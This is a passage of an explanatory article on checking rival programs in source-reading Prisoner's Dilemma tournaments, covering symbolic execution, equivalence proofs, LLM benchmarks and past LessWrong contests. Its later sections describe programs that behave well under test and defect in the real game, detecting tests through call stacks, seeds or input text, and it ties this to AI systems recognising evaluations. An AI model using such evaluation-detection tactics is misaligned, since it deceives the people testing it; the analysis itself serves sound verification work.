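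A proof that the rival has no trigger therefore has to come from the original code, with every path listed and a solver that handles each condition exactly. A language model can still help prepare that analysis. Before KLEE can start, someone has to write set-up code that specifies which inputs are unknown, which assumptions apply and what counts as a bad result. In *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues had a model write this code and correct it in response to error messages from the compiler and KLEE. Their system found 379 new security flaws in ten large C and C++ projects and confirmed each one on the unmodified program. Claude Code, with full access to the same projects but without this system, found 12. The system confirmed no flaws when the researchers removed the repeated corrections.

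A player should read such set-up code carefully, because a wrong assumption can exclude the input that triggers defection. If the model limits programs to 4,000 characters when the tournament allows 10,000, the proof will not cover the longer programs.

### Tools that work on Python

KLEE analyses compiled C and C++, so Gordian can't examine a Python rival directly. The player would first have to translate the rival into C, and the translation might change the rival's behaviour. AutoBug and ConcoLLMic can work on Python source code, but they rely on a model's judgement.

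CrossHair is a symbolic execution tool for Python. According to CrossHair's *How Does It Work?*, it calls the function under test with objects that behave like ordinary numbers or strings but contain expressions for Z3, an SMT solver. When Python reaches an `if`, CrossHair uses Z3 to check whether the condition must be true or must be false. If both outcomes are possible, it picks one at random, adds that choice to the path condition and records the other to try on a later run. When a run breaks the property, Z3 finds an input that reproduces the failure.

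The add-on package hypothesis-crosshair lets the property-based testing library Hypothesis use CrossHair to find inputs. Its example is a test that fails only for the number 123,456,789, which random testing would almost never produce. For the rival at the start of this section, a player could write the following test, where `rival_on_length` is a copy of the rival with `n` in place of `len(opp_source)`:

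```python
from hypothesis import given, settings, strategies as st

@settings(backend="crosshair")
@given(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=20000))
def test_first_move(n):
    assert rival_on_length(n, []) == "C"
```

If the test fails and reports 4,021, the player should run the original rival on a real file of that length, in case the copy contains a mistake.

A passing test is much weaker evidence than a failing one. According to CrossHair's *Limitations*, the absence of a counterexample doesn't guarantee that the property holds. The tool handles only deterministic code, so the player has to turn a rival's random draws into inputs. It may also misjudge code that checks whether two variables refer to the same object. CrossHair simplifies the details of some Python standard library errors, so a rival that reads an error message could act differently under analysis.

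CrossHair has also done poorly on harder code. It found no counterexample for any of the Python programs in Li and colleagues' set with handwritten properties, and it finished searching the rounding function without finding that 2.5 becomes 3. In Chen and colleagues' tests on 22 functions from real Python libraries, it ran out of time in 55% of runs, which they counted as zero coverage. A recent version, however, compares a slice of an unknown string with a fixed one in a single step instead of character by character. That should help with a secret opening if the rival stores the history as a string.

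ConcoLixir, Chen and colleagues' system, adds a language model to PyCT, a concolic tool for Python. The model suggests starting inputs, and the system calls it again when the solver fails or coverage stops rising. PyCT runs the program on each suggested input and collects new conditions from the run, so the solver can continue from the point that input reached.

| Programs tested | PyCT alone | Model's starting inputs alone | ConcoLixir |
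|---|---|---|---|
| 22 functions written for the test | 84.6% | 81.7% | 93.2% |
| 22 functions from six real libraries | 57.0% | 61.9% | 72.2% |
| 75 functions from two Python packages | 61.7% | 77.3% | 78.7% |

The figures are average line coverage. The model helped most where the code required text in a particular format. On a function that looks for phone numbers, dates and email addresses, coverage rose from 31.6% to 100%. All 1,190 runs cost $1.63 with GPT-4o mini, but they were slow. On the functions from the two packages, they averaged 24 seconds instead of 2.

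The model's starting inputs reduced coverage where the solver needed no help. Coverage of an access-control function fell from 100% to 77% because running the model's inputs first changed the order of a search with a fixed limit. In a follow-up experiment on the 22 specially written functions, calling the model only when coverage stalled added 10.6 percentage points to PyCT's result, compared with 6.6 for starting inputs alone. For a rival that mostly counts and compares moves, the player should run the solver first and call the model only when coverage stalls.

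## Comparing the rival with a known cooperative strategy

If a rival's program behaves exactly like a well-understood strategy, the player can rely on what they know about that strategy. Tit for tat is the obvious candidate. It never defects first, and it returns to cooperation one round after its opponent does. It finishes at most 5 points behind in any match, because an opponent who takes a 5-point lead by defecting has to give it back before taking another. In a ten-round match, the best reply is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which earns 32 points.

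These facts follow from the rule, so they hold for every program with the same behaviour. Tit for tat's reputation as a tournament winner, however, depends on the other entrants. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran Axelrod's contest with the surviving original programs, and tit for tat won again. But when they added every strategy in the Axelrod library, the best of the original entries came 16th.

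There are several ways to check that a rival matches a reference strategy:

| Comparison | Rivals it accepts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Exact copies | It rejects a copy with one extra comment |
| Normalised text | Copies with different spacing, comments or line endings | The comparison and Python may interpret the text differently |
| Same outputs on tests | Programs that agree on every tested input | They may differ on another input |
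| Proof of equivalence | Programs that agree on every input | A proof may be hard or impossible to find |

Tennenholtz's exact-copy program uses the first method. Normalising the texts means removing differences that shouldn't matter before comparing them. A 2020 tournament showed how this can fail.

### The 2020 Darwin Game

In October 2020, LessWrong forum user lsusr organised *The Darwin Game*, a tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. In each turn, both programs picked a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored. Two cooperative programs could take turns playing 2 and 3, averaging 2.5 points each per turn. Every entrant started with 100 copies of their program, and a program's share of the points in one round determined its share of the copies in the next.

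An entrant called Vanilla_cabs organised an alliance. In a similar game in 2017, a group had agreed to cooperate with each other and attack everyone else, but one member played both sides. Vanilla_cabs wanted the code to enforce the agreement this time. Each member would submit a program called CloneBot, which checked whether its opponent was also a CloneBot and cooperated fully if so. The alliance had ten members, although one never submitted a program.

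The members also wanted a chance to beat each other in the end, so each CloneBot had a section called the payload, which its author could write freely and which would take over in round 90. The comparison ignored the payload's contents, except to check that every line began with at least eight spaces, to keep the payload inside its own function.

Some members looked for ways around the check. An early version allowed a payload to redefine the program's other methods. Vanilla_cabs later said this weakness was a deliberate test of who would report it. One of the roughly three members who saw the code early reported it.

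Another member, Multicore, studied the final version. Before comparing two programs, CloneBot split each text into lines with Python's `splitlines()` function, rejoined the lines with standard newline characters and replaced tabs with spaces. Multicore first tried to insert line breaks unnoticed by using the form feed, a control character, but `splitlines()` converted them to ordinary newlines. Mixing tabs and spaces also failed, because Python 3 rejects ambiguous mixtures.

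Multicore then looked for the reverse, a character that `splitlines()` treats as the end of a line but Python doesn't when it runs a program. The group separator, written `\x1d` in Python, is one:

```python
shared = '# play with clones\nmove = "C"\n'
entry  = '# play with clones\x1dmove = "C"\n'

shared.splitlines() == entry.splitlines()   # True
```

Both texts split into the same two lines, so the comparison succeeds. When Python runs `shared`, it skips the comment and sets `move` to "C". When it runs `entry`, it finds no line break after "clones", so the whole text is a comment and nothing happens.

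Multicore replaced the newlines in CloneBot's shared code in this way, starting at the first comment in the function that chose each move. Python then treated the rest of the shared code as one long comment and ran Multicore's own code from the payload area. Every line of that code began with eight spaces, so it passed that test too. Finding the trick took more than eight hours.

The resulting program cooperated with the clones and used its own strategy against everyone else. According to the final report on *The Darwin Game*, it took the lead between rounds 21 and 40, and every other program eventually died out. The clones died out before their planned showdown in round 90, both in this game and in an unofficial run.

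Besides the loophole, Multicore benefited from two other people's programs, which were designed to give way to Multicore's, so the tournament doesn't show how much the loophole was worth by itself. But the alliance's check did accept a program that ran almost none of the code the check was supposed to guarantee.

### Comparing parsed programs

CloneBot's check failed because its rules for where a line ends differed from Python's. Any home-made normalisation has this weakness, since it imitates only part of the language. After the game, members suggested avoiding `splitlines()` or limiting the payload to one line. Either change would have closed this hole, but one member said the exploit made other holes seem likely.

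A sounder method is to let Python interpret both texts and compare the results:

```python
import ast

def same_program(a, b):
    return ast.dump(ast.parse(a)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(b))
```

`ast.parse` turns a program into a tree of statements without running it. The tree omits comments and spacing, so harmless differences in them don't affect a comparison with the known cooperative strategy's tree. Multicore's entry would have failed this comparison because the statements hidden in its comment would be missing from its tree. To allow a payload, the alliance could have removed the body of one named function from both trees and required everything else to match.

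Two programs with the same tree can still act differently if they use random numbers, read the clock or examine their own source code. For example, adding one space would change the behaviour of a program that defects when its own text has an odd number of characters, but the tree doesn't record spaces. Comparing programs like these requires their exact text.

### Testing against a strategy with a small memory

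No comparison of text will recognise someone who wrote the same strategy independently. This program plays tit for tat by counting the defections it still has to repay:

```python
def ledger(opp_source, history):
    owed = 0
    for move in history:
        if owed > 0:
            owed = owed - 1
        if move == "D":
            owed = owed + 1
    return "D" if owed > 0 else "C"
```

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for a difference in output, so it can compare `ledger` with tit for tat. Agreement on a sample of histories doesn't normally prove that the programs agree on all of them, but for strategies with a small memory, a short list of tests can cover matches of any length.

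A finite-state strategy is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its state determines its next move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. Tit for tat has two states, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects.

If a reference strategy with *m* states and a deterministic rival with at most *n* states ever behave differently, some sequence of at most *m* + *n* − 2 opponent moves reveals the difference. Tit for tat has two states, so for a rival with at most eight, the limit is 2 + 8 − 2 = 8 moves. There are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, sequences of eight moves, and playing each one also tests the shorter sequences it starts with. In each test, the player makes eight moves and checks the rival's replies through round nine.

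To see why the limit holds, put all ten states in one pool and sort them into groups:

1. Separate the states that cooperate from those that defect. This gives two groups.
2. Split a group if the same opponent move takes two of its states to different groups.
3. Repeat until a pass splits nothing. Later passes will then split nothing either.

Two states that separate on the first pass behave differently after one opponent move, those that separate on the second pass do so after two moves, and so on. Each useful pass adds at least one group, and the number of groups starts at two and can't exceed ten, so there are at most eight useful passes. If the two starting states are still in the same group after that, the programs respond identically to every sequence of opponent moves.

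Some rivals need all eight moves:

```python
def toll(opp_source, history):
    if "D" not in history:
        return "C"
    since = history[::-1].index("D")
    return "D" if since % 7 == 0 else "C"
```

Here `since` is the number of times the player has cooperated since last defecting. The program at first behaves like tit for tat, defecting right after the player defects. But if the player then cooperates seven times in a row, it defects again, and it keeps doing so every seventh round. It has eight states, one for a player who has never defected and seven for the possible remainders. Only one of the 256 sequences exposes it, a defection followed by seven cooperations. A player who tried 100 of the sequences at random would miss that sequence 61% of the time.

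The guarantee depends on the limit of eight states. Changing the 7 to an 8 gives `toll` a ninth state, and the new version passes all 256 tests. A round counter breaks the assumption more thoroughly:

```python
    if len(history) == 150:
        return "D"
```

Adding these lines to tit for tat produces a program with 301 states, because it must track the round as well as the last move. All 256 tests end long before round 151, so they show nothing wrong. With the correct number of states, the formula gives a limit of 301 moves, which is longer than a 200-round match, so it saves no work.

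Tests alone can't establish how many states a rival has, so the player has to work out an upper limit from the code. Uses of `len(history)`, running totals and loops over the whole history can indicate that a rival has many states, though `ledger` has a running total and needs only two. The method saves little in a ten-round match, where it covers 511 histories instead of 1,023. In a 200-round match with an eight-state rival, it covers 256 sequences instead of 2<sup>199</sup>.

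### Following both programs together

If the player can identify the rival's states in the code, a search called the product-machine algorithm needs far fewer steps. It tracks pairs of states, one from each program:

1. Start with the pair of starting states.
2. Check whether both states produce the same move. If they don't, stop and report the opponent moves that led there.
3. Otherwise, find the next pair after the opponent cooperates and the next pair after the opponent defects.
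4. Add any new pairs to the end of a queue and repeat with the next pair in the queue.
5. If the queue runs out without a difference, the programs are equivalent.

One program has two states and the other has eight, so there are at most 16 pairs of states to check. Comparing `toll` with tit for tat takes nine. The programs choose the same move in the first eight pairs, but in the ninth, reached after D, C, C, C, C, C, C, C, `toll` defects and tit for tat cooperates. The search tries shorter sequences first, so the sequence it finds is always one of the shortest that make the programs choose different moves.

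For `ledger`, the search finds only two pairs, tit for tat's cooperative state with `owed` at 0 and its defecting state with `owed` at 1. The programs choose the same move in both pairs, and every opponent move leads back to one of the two. This proves that the programs match in games of any length.

A language model can turn a rival's code into a table of states. The player should then run both the table and the original program on many histories and compare the results, because the proof covers only the table. If the rival reads the player's source code, the table should use the exact version the player will submit.

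### Fingerprints for finding the right reference

The player must first choose a strategy to compare the rival with, and the Axelrod library contains more than 250. A behavioural fingerprint can narrow the choice. In the mathematician Daniel Ashlock's version, the strategy being tested plays long matches against a noisy form of a known opponent, often tit for tat. In each round, the opponent cooperates with probability *x*, defects with probability *y*, and otherwise follows its usual rule. The fingerprint is the tested strategy's average score per round for many values of *x* and *y*.

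When tit for tat plays a noisy tit for tat, its average score is

(3*x*<sup>2</sup> + 5*xy* + *y*<sup>2</sup>)/(*x* + *y*)<sup>2</sup>.

If *x* and *y* add up to 1, the opponent plays at random. The next table gives the long-run scores in that case for tit for tat, `toll` and the well-known strategy win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1.

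| Opponent's probability of cooperating | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | `toll` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.56 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| 0.8 | 2.76 | 3.30 | 2.86 |

The first two strategies score the same against coin flips but very differently against the other opponents, so a fingerprint uses many settings. `toll` is much harder to tell from tit for tat, because random opponents rarely cooperate seven times in a row. A fingerprint can quickly find a likely match among hundreds of strategies, but a differential test or proof has to confirm it.

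### How well models judge equivalence

A player could also show both programs to a language model and ask whether they behave the same. *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on this task with 2,400 pairs of programs. Half the pairs in each of six categories were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%.

| Type of pair | Average of 19 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Python, renamed variables | 78.1% | 96.5% |
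| Python, different algorithms | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Python, different algorithms and renamed variables | 68.5% | 88.5% |
| Assembly code, optimised | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Graphics-processor code, reorganised | 53.4% | 63.8% |
| C, statements removed | 49.0% | 76.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest overall, at 82.3%. The last category most resembles a search for hidden triggers, because it requires working out whether the missing statements could ever run and change anything. The average model did no better than guessing on it, but those C programs averaged 541 lines, far longer than most Prisoner's Dilemma strategies.

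The models also tended to call similar-looking programs equivalent and different-looking ones inequivalent. A rival's author can exploit this by copying tit for tat and adding one small exception, while an honest author's program, like `ledger`, may fail the check because it looks different from tit for tat.

Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, found similar problems with programs people had written for contests. On pairs of Python programs, o4-mini recognised 80% of the equivalent pairs and 93% of the inequivalent ones. The share of inequivalent pairs that it accepted as equivalent rose with difficulty, from 5.5% to 33.3%.

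Sun and colleagues ran the same model three times on each of 900 pairs, and its answers were inconsistent for 18% of them. It was wrong at least twice on 81 pairs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, also got 24 of those wrong. Of the 72 errors the researchers classified, 17 came from problems with the official answers, which depended on whether each program had passed a contest's tests.

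### Asking for an input that separates them

It is safer to ask a model for an input on which the two programs differ, because the player can check the answer by running both. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) turns this task into a training game for two models. One model, Alice, receives a program and writes a variant that behaves differently on at least one input. Alice must supply such an input, and the researchers run both programs on it to confirm the difference. The other model, Bob, sees both programs and wins if it finds an input on which they differ. Otherwise, Alice wins.

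Alice's job is much like that of a rival who disguises a trigger, and Bob's is like that of the player. Both are GPT-4o mini models. Alice trained for seven rounds to write harder variants, and Bob then trained once on its own correct answers. Bob's success rate rose from 88.37% to 91.67% on variants of programs that neither model had trained on, and from 75.99% to 86.98% on variants of the training programs.

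The training carried over only weakly to other tasks. Bob's accuracy at spotting vulnerable C and C++ code rose from 55.23% to 55.60%. On a test with swapped Python function names, its accuracy rose from 1.65% to 5.35%, but that of a second model, GPT-4.1 nano, fell from 2.80% to 2.50%. These are small, older models, so their success rates are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

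If Bob finds an input on which the two programs differ, he proves they aren't equivalent, but his failure to find one doesn't prove that they are. Alice could, for instance, hide the difference behind a cryptographic puzzle, a tactic the researchers wanted to discourage. Their test code at first mistakenly checked whether two outputs were the same object in Python's memory instead of whether they had the same value, so it accepted some pairs of programs that didn't differ on the chosen input. A player who writes a differential test should first try it on two programs known to be equivalent.

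### Asking for a proof

A proof of equivalence usually describes how the two programs' variables correspond. The proof for `ledger` relies on `owed` being 1 if the player's last move was a defection and 0 otherwise. This is true before the first round, when `owed` is 0 and nobody has defected. In each later round, the program first reduces `owed` to 0 if it was 1, then adds 1 if the player has just defected, so this stays true. `ledger` therefore defects exactly when tit for tat does.

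In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five recent models to write proofs like this in a format that software could check. The models worked on 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each of two small programming languages with unfamiliar symbols. One language also reversed the usual meaning of conditions in `if` statements and loops. The models could leave some steps as assumptions for an SMT solver to confirm.

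| Model | Correct verdict without a formal proof | Accepted proof on the first try | Share of code in accepted proofs left to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | 94.1% |

Every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have had a perfect score in the first column, which makes the proofs more informative than the verdicts. Qwen gave the right verdict almost every time but produced an acceptable proof in only 40% of cases, and those proofs relied on the solver for nearly all of the code.

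A convincing explanation can contain a false step. In one example, two programs for drawing a fractal both reset some variables between pixels, one at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next. Opus correctly judged the programs equivalent, but in its explanation it wrongly stated that the variables matched at the start of every pass through the main loop, when they don't match between pixels. In its formal proof, Opus described the three possible situations separately, and the checker accepted the proof.

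Feedback from the checker raised the share of accepted proofs from 56.4% to 79.7% overall, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Opus. Models were less reliable as their own checkers, accepting 27 of the 411 individual steps that the solver had shown to be false.

The solver examined loops only up to a fixed number of passes, so even an accepted proof could miss a difference that appears only later, such as a defection in round 151. But if a strategy's only loop goes through the history once, 199 passes are enough for a 200-round match.

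### When a narrower property is enough

Equivalence is often a stricter test than the player needs. A player who insisted on equivalence to tit for tat would reject tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, even though it is at least as easy to cooperate with.

If neither the player's program nor the rival ever defects first, both will cooperate throughout the match, so it doesn't matter how the rival would have responded to a defection. A player who plans to submit such a program can therefore find out whether a deterministic rival will cooperate throughout by running the single test match against constant cooperation described earlier.

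An even shorter run is enough for a finite-state rival. If the opponent always cooperates, a rival with eight states must return to an earlier state within eight moves and then repeat itself, so eight rounds without a defection prove that it never defects first, however long the match is. Showing by testing that it is equivalent to tit for tat took 256 matches of nine rounds.

Other plans depend on other properties:

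| The player's plan | What to check |
|---|---|
| Never defect first | Whether the rival ever defects first |
| Defect only in the last round | The same, because the rival has no chance to respond |
| Defect once in the middle of the match | How the rival responds, and whether it goes back to cooperating |
| Defect throughout | The rival's moves against constant defection |

`toll` passes the first check and is a good partner for a player who never defects. It fails the third check because it keeps defecting every seventh round after a single defection.

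The player should also check for forgiveness if the tournament adds noise by occasionally changing a program's move. With a 1% chance of an error in each round, a player who means to cooperate for 200 rounds has an 87% chance of defecting at least once by accident. Two programs that never defect first can then end up punishing each other, so the player needs to know how many rounds of cooperation it takes to get the rival to cooperate again. For a finite-state rival, the player can trace its moves from each state it can reach, assuming the player cooperates in every round.

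## Rivals that stall, detect or punish a test

An author who expects other players to run their program can write it to run too slowly to test, behave better in a test than in the game, or harm whoever runs it. The best evidence of such tactics comes from three tournaments that members of the LessWrong forum held in 2013, 2014 and 2020. All three were small and informal, and some of the details come only from participants' comments.

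### The 2013 tournament

The 2013 tournament was a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for programs written in Scheme. Each of the 21 programs played every other program once. In each match, a program received its opponent's source code, could run it, and had ten seconds to return a move.

The top three programs all ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. That might suggest that examining a rival is a waste of effort, but the organiser ran the tournament only once. Three entrants had submitted identical programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28 points, so luck alone could produce a gap of four. When a participant ran the same entries another 100 times, the three identical programs averaged within 0.1 points of each other, and the order at the top changed:

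| Program | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with simple cooperators, otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.08 |
| Runs its opponent and copies the move if the opponent passes an extra check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Random, defects 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| Runs its opponent and checks whether the opponent's length changes | 34 | 34.37 |
| Random, defects half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
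| Random, defects half the time | 38 | 32.03 |

The two best programs in the reruns also defected a lot. The second of these never cooperated in the official games, because no opponent met its conditions. Another participant looked at the programs that had cooperated with it and found that all but two would have cooperated with any program that always defects. Defecting scores well when so many programs cooperate carelessly, so a different program might have won if the entrants had tested their opponents carefully.

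### How stalling paid

An entrant called Quinn wrote the program with the best average. It cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated, and waited nine seconds before defecting against every other program.

The organiser had published an example entry that ran its opponent on a program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent did. Quinn expected other entrants to use similar tests. The program passed them quickly by cooperating, so that the testers would cooperate in return, and then defected in the real game.

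The wait was meant for rivals that ran Quinn's program on anything else. One run used nine of the rival's ten seconds, and a second run took it past the limit. Under the rules, a program that failed to return a move scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if that program had defected. A program that timed out against a defector therefore got 0 points, and the defector got 1.

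| What the rival would have done after its tests | Points without the wait | Points if the rival times out |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 each | 1 for Quinn, 0 for the rival |
| Cooperate | The temptation payoff for Quinn, 0 for the rival | 1 for Quinn, 0 for the rival |

Quinn assumed that a rival that ran the program twice would discover the defection and defect too. In that case, Quinn lost nothing from the wait and took a point from a competitor. But if the rival would have cooperated, Quinn missed the temptation payoff because of the wait. This may have happened in the official run, where one of the programs that timed out against Quinn's had cooperated with the program that defected against everyone.

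The wait improved Quinn's ranking by lowering other scores, so it probably explains little of the 37.08 average. Most of that must have come from defecting against programs that cooperated.

The organiser had chosen the timeout rule so that nobody would gain by making an opponent fail. Before the tournament, a participant pointed out that the rule protected each player's own score, but entrants were competing for rank, so they would benefit when a competitor lost a point. If a timeout counts as a defection, the rival in the table's top row gets 1 point with or without the wait, and the advantage disappears.

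### Timers and their defaults

The obvious defence is a timer. Several entries in 2013 ran the opponent in a separate thread and, if it took too long, stopped it and defected. A program with ten seconds could limit each run to three, which would leave it seven seconds to choose a move after stopping Quinn's program.

A timer can fail when it runs in the same process as the code it is supposed to stop. In a trial before the tournament, the organiser's ten-second timer took about 18 seconds to end an infinite loop. A participant warned that programs running each other would start many more timers, all competing for processor time, and recommended running the organiser's timer in a separate process.

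Nested timers caused a different problem in 2014. The tournament's timer stopped a run by raising an error, but the same function caught every error raised inside it. When one timed run contained another, the inner timer could catch the outer timer's stop signal. This fault let a program that one participant had written to test their own entry beat one of the tournament's sample programs 500 to 0.

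A tester can also run opponents in an interpreter whose clock runs fast, as one participant suggested in 2013, so that a long wait ends almost immediately. This defeats a `sleep` command but not a rival that spends nine seconds on real calculations. Another idea was to delete the waits from the opponent's code. Quinn had heard of this and added a decoy condition to mislead anyone who tried it, but nobody did.

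Any timer needs a default move. If a program cooperates after a timeout, a rival can stall during the test and defect in the game, earning 5 points. If it defects after a timeout, two honest programs that run each other can both time out and get 1 point each. The ε-grounded FairBot reduces this problem because its random exit usually ends the chain of simulations early. A participant proposed the same rule in the discussion before the 2013 tournament, years before Oesterheld published it.

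An author who wants cooperation should therefore make the program quick to test. DavidMonRoBot, one of the two programs that tied for first place in 2014, spent only a few hundred milliseconds on its simulations so that opponents running it would be less likely to time out.

### Testing for simulation in 2014

The 2014 tournament had 11 entries and matches of 100 rounds. Programs couldn't read each other's code, but they could run each other from any history they chose. The organiser repeated the tournament 1,000 times.

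An entry called TwoFacedTit tried to detect whether its opponent was simulating it. Each turn, it ran the opponent against MirrorBot, a sample program that runs its own opponent before moving. If the opponent also ran its opponent, the two would keep running each other. If the run took more than 10 milliseconds, TwoFacedTit treated the delay as a sign of simulation and cooperated. Otherwise it played tit for tat and defected in the last round.

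But this test detects whether an opponent runs other programs. Such an opponent does so in every match, so the test doesn't show whether the current run is a simulation or the real game. TwoFacedTit would usually get the same result in both, and so behave well in both. It survived the first stage in 999 of the 1,000 tournaments but never won, and its author suspected that it did well mainly because it was similar to tit for tat.

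DavidMonRoBot used a similar probe to find opponents it could exploit. It ran each opponent against a program that never returns a move. If the opponent still returned a move in time, it probably wasn't running other programs, and DavidMonRoBot looked a few moves ahead for a profitable defection. Only three entries were like this, and the bot's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

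SimHatingTitForTat played tit for tat until its opponent departed from it, then punished the opponent for the rest of the match. It didn't try to detect simulation. An opponent can hide that it runs other programs, but it can't exploit what it learns without making a move that the other program sees. This strategy gave SimHatingTitForTat the second-highest average score, though it rarely got past the second stage.

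### Traps in the 2020 Darwin Game

The Darwin Game, in which one entrant fooled an alliance's text comparison, also allowed programs to run each other. The organiser would disqualify any program that crashed or used too much computing power, then restart the game without it. Entrants explained in the discussion of *The Darwin Game* that a rival could recognise a test and then crash on purpose or loop forever, which would get the tester disqualified.

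The threat of a trap had more effect than any actual trap. An entrant called Taleuntum wrote a program that crashed simulators and didn't submit it, but told the alliance that such a program was in the game. One member later said they might have submitted a simulator if they hadn't believed this. Another entrant did include a trap, set to become active late in the game. In the comments on the early rounds of *The Darwin Game*, the organiser confirmed there were no disqualifications.

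Taleuntum had found two ways to detect a test by AbstractSpyTreeBot, a simulator that another entrant had published:

- **Missing moves.** In a real match, a program could store its opponent's earlier moves. The simulator created a new copy of the program each time and gave it only the latest move. A program that received a previous move but had none stored was therefore in a test.
- **The call stack.** This is the list of functions that are waiting for another function to finish. During a test, it included the simulator's own `move` function.

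A tester can supply the missing moves by starting a new copy and replaying the whole match. Running the test in a separate process hides the simulator's functions, but Taleuntum found this too slow. The organiser guaranteed only that a program averaging at most half a millisecond per move would be fast enough.

MeasureBot, an entry in *The Darwin Game*, attacked programs that ran it. It searched the call stack for the other program and replaced that program's `move` function with one that always returned 0. MeasureBot could then play 5 every turn and take all the points. It led for the first 20 rounds of the final run, but it also had a long list of ordinary rules for other opponents. Its author described the attack as only a small boost in the early game, since simulators were rare.

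The winner, Multicore, ran an opponent only if the opponent's source code contained at most two opening parentheses. The rules required two functions, and defining them used both parentheses, so such an opponent couldn't call a function to inspect the stack or draw a random number. Against all other opponents, Multicore's program used fixed rules.

This filter was easy to apply but not completely safe. The Python statement `while True: pass` loops forever without parentheses, so a program could check for missing moves and then hang the tester. The filter also excluded harmless programs. Another entrant had avoided random choices so that others could simulate the entry safely, and was sorry to learn that some considered more than two parentheses too risky.

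### When a program can change without looking different

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem about the general case of these tactics, in which players can always change what their programs do without the other side noticing.

In their model, a program receives a belief, which is a list of programs the other player may have submitted, with a probability for each. The belief can depend on the program the other player actually submitted. With full access to the code, the belief gives that program a probability of 1. With no access, the belief is the same whatever the other player submits.

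A player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever move it chooses, it can replace its program with one that makes that move but produces the same belief on the other side. This must hold for any program the player might submit and any belief it might receive.

The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game, in which the players simply choose moves. (It covers equilibria in which the players don't randomise.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The reasoning is short:

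1. Suppose two programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium.
2. Player 1 switches to a program that looks the same to player 2 but defects.
3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
4. Player 1 now gets 5 points instead of 3, so the original programs weren't an equilibrium after all.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does when programs can read each other's code.

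Undetectable deviations also require enough programs that look alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every program must have at least one lookalike that plays the opposite move. When players see the exact source code, no two different programs look alike, so the theorem doesn't apply. This is why Tennenholtz's exact-copy program can sustain cooperation.

Many real cases lie between these extremes. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. They leave open whether this holds in general, because extra information also changes the programs' inputs and could change their behaviour.

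### Why a fixed set of tests isn't enough

Suppose the player can't read the rival's code and decides whether to cooperate by running it on a known set of inputs, `TESTS`. This rival passes every time:

```python
def rival(opp_source):
    if opp_source in TESTS:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The size of the test set makes no difference if the live input isn't in it. Duclaux and colleagues apply their theorem to black-box testing and conclude that tests can deter bad behaviour only if the program can't tell test inputs from real ones. They add that the same concern arises with AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated. Quinn's 2013 program exploited a test set that contained only one kind of input, a program that always cooperates.

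Keeping the tests secret helps less than one might expect. Suppose a rival knows the live input and defects on that input alone. The player tests *n* inputs chosen at random from *N* possible ones, so the chance of catching the rival is *n*/*N*. If caught, the rival faces a defection and gets 1 point. Otherwise it gets 5. Its expected payoff is

5 − 4*n*/*N*,

compared with 3 for honest cooperation. To remove the rival's incentive to cheat, the player would have to test at least half of all possible inputs. If the input is a source file of 2,000 characters, that is out of the question.

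### Making the test look like the game

The way out is to include the live input among the tests, as a player can in a one-shot game. To behave differently in the test, the rival then needs some other sign that it is being tested, and this can come only from its surroundings:

```python
import inspect

def rival(opp_source):
    if len(inspect.stack()) > MATCH_DEPTH:
        return "C"
    return "D"
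```

`inspect.stack()` lists the functions on the call stack, and `MATCH_DEPTH` is the number of entries in an official match. The rival cooperates if the player's test calls it from inside one extra function, but defects in an official match.

| What may reveal the test | Can the tester control it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | Yes | Pass the exact source code that will play |
| Saved moves or files | Yes | Start afresh and replay the history from the first round |
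| Time of day | Yes, if the match time is known | Set the clock to that time |
| Elapsed time | Partly | Use similar hardware or control the program's clock |
| Call depth | Yes before submission, but usually not during play | Start the rival in a new process, exactly as the match does |
| Random source | Partly | Use the same generator and many different seeds |
| Machine and software | Partly | Use the organiser's published environment |

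A rival can also detect a test from the input text. To avoid endless simulation, some programs in 2013 gave the simulated opponent an altered copy of themselves, for instance one with a counter. The entry that came fourth in the reruns exploited this by recording the length of its opponent's code and defecting if a nested run showed a different length.

A fixed random seed can also reveal a test. In current versions of Python, the first number from `random.random()` after setting the seed to 0 is always 0.8444218515250481. A rival could cooperate whenever it draws that number, and a player who always tests with seed 0 would never see it defect. The player should choose seeds the way the organiser does.

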